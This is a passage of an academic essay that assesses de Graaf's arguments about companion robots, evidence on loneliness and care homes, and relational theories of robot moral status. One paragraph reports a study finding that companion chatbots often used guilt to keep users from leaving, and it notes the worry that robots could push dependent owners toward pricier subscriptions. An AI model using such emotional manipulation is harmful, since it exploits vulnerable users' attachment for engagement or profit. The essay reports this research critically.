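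This could happen to Joan as easily as to Mary. Joan knows that the robot does not love her, but she could still lose patience with a sister who complains about sore knees. So acting "as if", as de Graaf describes it, does not protect people from the harms that worry her most. Her satisfaction standard helps even less, because a more satisfying robot may make other people seem worse by comparison.

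Satisfaction can also leave users open to exploitation. De Graaf, drawing on the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, warns that companies may exploit the dependence these bonds create. For example, a company could have a robot recommend a more expensive subscription to an owner who is afraid of losing the robot, even if she does not believe it loves her. There is evidence of something similar in chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that over a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt to keep the user from leaving. In their experiments, such replies prolonged conversations.

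### The evidence on well-being and human contact

De Graaf supports her worries largely by analogy. She cites a study from 2000 in which adolescents who used the internet more reported worse relationships with their mothers and friends, and books that blame digital media for narcissism and dishonesty. The study is weak support even for a claim about the internet, since teenagers who get on badly with their families may go online to avoid them. Her own premise about technical mediation also makes it doubtful that the study applies to robots. If each technology shapes conduct in its own way, a robot seal in a shared lounge may have quite different effects from a computer in a bedroom.

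The care-house study that she cites for the benefits of robots suggests that they can increase human contact rather than reduce it. In *Living with seal robots*, Wada and Shibata (2007) put two Paros in a Japanese care house and kept them switched on for more than nine hours a day. They filmed the public areas for over two months and tested residents' urine for stress-related hormones. Social interaction increased, and the residents' physical reactions to stress appeared to improve. A before-and-after comparison in one home cannot rule out other causes, including the novelty of taking part, and Shibata had an interest in the result because he invented Paro. Still, a robot plausibly gives people something to talk about, as Andy's doll did before it became his confidant.

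Van Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested deception and attachment more directly. Older adults in two retirement villages had eight teaching sessions with the humanoid robot Pepper over four weeks. Pepper behaved emotionally with some participants and not with others, which made no apparent difference to how well they accepted the robot or how attached they became. Attachment stayed between low and medium throughout. The result is mildly reassuring, but participants saw Pepper only twice a week, for lessons rather than companionship, and a lonely person with a robot at home might respond differently.

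When people can choose, they do not seem eager to replace each other with robots. Turkle reports that most of the residents she studied chose a member of her research team over a robot. This may overstate the preference, since visiting researchers are unusually attentive company, but the finding is notable because Turkle herself fears that people will prefer machines. In one home, residents were so much more interested in a research assistant than in the Paro he brought that the management ended the study, and the residents lost his company without having chosen to.

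Sparrow and Sparrow expect robots to reduce human contact because managers will use them to replace staff. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes at the time, which gave managers a strong reason to do so. Even a cleaning robot could do harm, because the cleaner is one of the few people many residents talk to. If Sparrow and Sparrow are right, the danger depends less on how attached residents become to robots than on how managers set staffing levels, and a study of users' feelings would not detect it.

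There is more experimental evidence on chatbots, and it is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and they observed reductions over a week. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks, assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with others. Because participants decided how much to use it, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Both findings could be true if, for example, a chatbot relieved someone's loneliness one evening but made them less likely to phone a friend the next day.

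Neither chatbot study can establish how robots affect human relationships. A chatbot usually converses far better than Paro, but it goes wherever its user's phone goes and cannot sit in a lounge for several residents to stroke and talk about.

De Graaf saw in 2016 that studies of this kind would not be enough. She thought questionnaires were a poor way to find out how a new technology affects people, because people are mostly unaware of its effects. She also noted that the companies supplying innovations often pay for the research. She called for repeated, long-term observation in different cultures and in the places where people live with robots. Wada and Shibata came closest by filming residents for two months, whereas the Pepper and chatbot studies relied heavily on participants' self-reports. To test her fear that robots will replace people, researchers would have to record who visits,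 who phones and how many hours staff spend with each resident, starting before the robot arrives and continuing long after the novelty has worn off. They would also need to compare the results with those from similar homes without robots.

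## Moral status: de Graaf and the relational view

De Graaf's worries about dependence and lost company concern harm to people. Her article also spends about a page on what kind of thing a robot is and whether morality applies to it. She later says she settles for companionship instead of friendship because this discussion reaches no clear result.

### A new category of being

De Graaf thinks social robots seem animate because they move and talk, and inanimate because they are programmed machines. She infers that "a new ontological category" may be about to emerge, meaning a basic kind of thing alongside living beings and ordinary objects. Her first evidence is that children consistently sort living things from nonliving ones from the age of five, but young children find it hard to say where a robot belongs.

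This is better evidence about children's concepts than about robots. A child can be unsure whether a whale is a fish without the whale being a new kind of animal. Children's answers also change with small cues. *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard's (2020) review of the benefits and risks of human–robot relationships, describes a study of an expressive robot called Zeno. Children were more likely to rate Zeno as "like a machine" if they saw the operator press a button on its chest than if the operator triggered the same behaviour remotely.

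Prescott and Robillard place social robots firmly among designed machines, though near the boundary with living things. To explain people's mixed responses, they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "stances". Someone can see a robot as a physical object that will fall if it tips too far, as a product with a purpose, or as an agent with goals, and can hold more than one of these views at once. An owner may think her robot is listening because it wants to help, and then plug it in to charge, without needing a new category of being to do both.

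De Graaf makes increasingly strong claims about robots. She calls them a new "technological genre", then a new ontological category, and finally says that people need to see them as the evolution of a new species. She supports the last claim partly by describing robots as "living glue" between the physical and digital worlds, which is a metaphor. The claim that robots are a new genre is plausible, and it is enough to justify studying bonds with robots separately from attachments to cars or wedding rings.

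### Agency, standing and perception

De Graaf concludes from the idea of a new species that people must consider robots to have autonomy and consciousness, and that robots need moral and intellectual features. Yet a page earlier she writes that existing robots "are not sentient and lack feelings". So far she has shown only that people perceive agency in robots, so she is again inferring what robots are from how users see them.

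Part of the trouble is that she runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence:

- Can robots act morally, so that they could deserve blame?
- Do people owe robots anything for the robots' own sake? If so, robots have moral standing.
- Do people perceive robots as moral agents, or as having moral standing?

A baby has moral standing but cannot act morally. According to *Social Robots and Society*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks robots, by contrast, can be moral agents but cannot be wronged. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, accordingly treat research on robots as moral agents as separate from research on robots as objects of moral concern.

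In her subsection "Moral Agency for Robots", de Graaf reports that owners of robotic pets credit them with agency and social standing, but seldom with moral standing. She takes this to mean that people are not ready to give a robot companion human rights. Human rights are a much higher bar than moral standing, since most people who would refuse human rights to a cat still think it wrong to hurt one.

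Another finding, on perceived agency, comes from a 2015 experiment by the psychologist Bertram Malle's group. Participants considered a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one person, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence in three studies that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. The difference may depend on the dilemma. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies set in a national security context and found that people seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans, but blamed the two to different degrees.

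These studies show that people will blame robots in a story, but they don't show that robots deserve blame, since people also swear at cars that won't start. Blaming a robot also doesn't imply that it has moral standing. Someone who blames a robot for letting four people die may see nothing wrong with scrapping it. De Graaf introduces the finding about blame with "yet", as if it counted against the finding about robotic pets, but the two are compatible.

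She then says that such arguments oblige us to develop robots with morality and sound judgement. A better reason to do so is that a care robot that decides whether to wake a nurse can hurt a patient by deciding badly, even if nobody ever blames robots for anything. A few paragraphs later, de Graaf calls the whole discussion of robot morality "inconclusive". That is fair, but it weakens her demand that people consider robots conscious.

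### The relational view

Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel take a relational view of moral status, arguing that a being's moral standing depends on how people encounter and relate to it, not on its inner properties alone. They disagree with the usual approach, which starts by choosing a property, such as the capacity to suffer, and checking whether the being has it.

In 2009, Coeckelbergh proposed a turn "from mind to interaction" to judge how robots affect people's lives. In 2010, he took a similar approach to whether robots themselves deserve moral consideration. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, a conference paper on the same theme, he accepts that current robots do not meet the usual criteria. For the foreseeable future, he expects at most "robot zombies" that imitate consciousness and emotion.

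Coeckelbergh has two main objections to basing moral standing on a being's properties. If standing requires a property such as rationality, infants seem to lack standing, although almost everyone thinks they matter morally. The approach also requires proof of inner states, a difficulty he had already raised in 2009. He therefore treats moral consideration as something people give within particular relationships and societies. In his view, a being's properties still count, but only as people experience them. Consideration also comes in degrees, so people might owe a robot something well short of rights.

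For example, Coeckelbergh suggests comparing how an industrial society relates to pigs with how people relate to pets before asking what kind of animal a pig is. By the same reasoning, a robot that has lived with a family for years might have a claim to some consideration that a welding robot does not, even if neither feels anything. In his later work *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he also examines what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status.

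As Loh and Loh summarise Gunkel's relational turn, questions about the moral status of robots are less about robots than about "us", and whom that word includes and excludes. *Social Robots and Society* describes Chris Wareham's related position, which draws on the Ubuntu idea that people become persons through other persons. Wareham thinks robots could become persons in the same way, if people treated them as persons and welcomed them into the moral community.

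### Can appearances settle what people owe?

Critics reply that appearances may mislead, and that moral standing should depend on whether a being can be harmed. Müller argues that someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, any more than they could wrong a pencil or a toaster. Véliz calls such technologies "moral zombies" because they have no consciousness or feelings.

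Defenders of the relational view can answer that people know others' inner states only through encounters, much as Danaher argues about friendship. Critics who appeal to a being's real feelings are therefore also relying on how it appears to them.

This is right about how people know things, but it does not follow that moral standing itself depends on the encounter. Suppose a patient wakes during surgery, unable to move or speak because of a muscle relaxant. Everyone in the room relates to her as unconscious, but she feels the knife. The surgeon has a reason to stop even though he does not know it. A relational theorist could say that a brain monitor would provide another encounter, in which she would appear differently. But the monitor's reading would be better than the surgeon's impression only because it more accurately showed whether she was in pain.

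Encounters with companion robots are also unusually poor evidence. In *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots*, Massa, Bisconti and Nardi (2022) argue that such a robot works like a mirror, confirming what its user already expects from the relationship.

The relational view has a further difficulty with beings that people treat badly. If moral standing depended on how people relate to a being, a stray dog that everyone ignores might have less standing than a popular robot. Coeckelbergh insists that people can and must evaluate such differences critically. But they need a standard for doing so, and the obvious one is how much the dog suffers, which is a fact about the dog rather than about how people relate to it. The relational view is more convincing as an account of how people come to grant standing, and as a warning against being too sure which beings lack it.

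### Where de Graaf stands

De Graaf takes her method and her idea of companionship from Coeckelbergh, but she does not argue for the relational view of moral status. She cites neither his 2010 argument about moral consideration nor anything by Gunkel. She uses perception to judge what is good for users, whereas they use it to think about what people owe to robots. She comes closest to them when she asks whether treating robots as more than lifeless objects could support "the possibility of moral symmetry". Her answer covers only what a user would have to perceive to have a friend, and she never says that perceiving a robot as an equal makes it an equal.

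If a woman kicks her robot dog in front of her son, a follower of Coeckelbergh could ask whether the family's life with the dog has given it some claim to better treatment. De Graaf can object to the kick without giving the dog any claim. She writes that young people in particular carry over how they treat one kind of being to another, for example from animals to humans, so the boy might learn to be rougher with real dogs or other children. Kant opposed cruelty to animals for a similar reason, and Loh and Loh report that Kate Darling uses this kind of argument to defend rights for robots. The argument is weakest in its evidence, because de Graaf cites a book about animal abuse and domestic violence, and mistreating robots may not have the same effect.

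Citing research on children and robots, de Graaf also suggests that people may accept robotic companionship without the moral responsibilities of a reciprocal relationship. If people owe robots nothing, this doesn't wrong the robot, so the worry has to be about the person, who may get used to company without obligations.

Prescott and Robillard also call their view relational, and their sense of the word fits de Graaf better than the sense in Coeckelbergh's later work. They argue that the patterns and consequences of interaction matter more than the category robots belong to, but they weigh those consequences for people and do not argue that robots have moral standing. They also think Aristotle's ideal of friendship may be the wrong benchmark, since people value many unequal relationships, including those with pets.

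Prescott and Robillard's main addition is an account of which relationships carry more risk. They expect more danger where a relationship is intense, emotional or competitive, or where the robot has more power than the person. A customer who asks a shop robot for directions, by contrast, has a brief, practical exchange and can end it at will. De Graaf treats one-sided bonds more or less alike, so this is a useful refinement. However, Prescott and Robillard take the scheme from research on how people rate human relationships and do not test it on robots.

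They are more optimistic than de Graaf about human contact, and ask critics to explain step by step how robots would replace it. Their evidence of benefits is limited too. In a review of 95 studies with older people, most reported that robots could improve positive emotions, but only nine reported an effect on relationships. A narrower review of randomised studies found no robust effects in the pooled results.

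### What the public would grant

In 2016 de Graaf called for research on robot rights in different cultures, and she later did some with the philosopher Frank Hindriks and the computer scientist Koen Hindriks. For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), they surveyed 439 people from the United States, Europe and Asia online. Participants rated 20 possible rights and 21 reasons for granting rights on seven-point scales. Support averaged 5.02 for basic "robot rights", such as access to energy and updates, but 3.47 for sociopolitical rights, such as voting and owning property. These results add detail to the article's claim that people are not ready to give robots human rights, since many participants would accept narrower rights, including a right not to be abused. The results are weaker evidence that people think robots have moral standing. De Graaf and her colleagues acknowledge that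 participants may have read some of the rights as operating requirements, and suggest that they may have seen abuse as damage to someone's property. Nearly 72 per cent of participants rarely or never encountered robots, so the survey cannot confirm what the article says about robot owners.

The survey paper discusses Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, and presents consulting the public as consistent with their view. But its participants seem to have reasoned in the way Coeckelbergh and Gunkel criticise. Their willingness to grant rights depended on what they believed robots could think and feel, now or in the future, and they found reasons such as pain and conscience more convincing than reasons such as language and learning. For many people, even the ability to feel may not be enough, at least in law. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* reports a survey by Martínez and Winter in which only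 about a third of US adults were likely to support personhood and standing for sentient AI. Anyone who wants people's responses to decide the moral status of robots has to account for the many people who think it depends on what robots are like inside.
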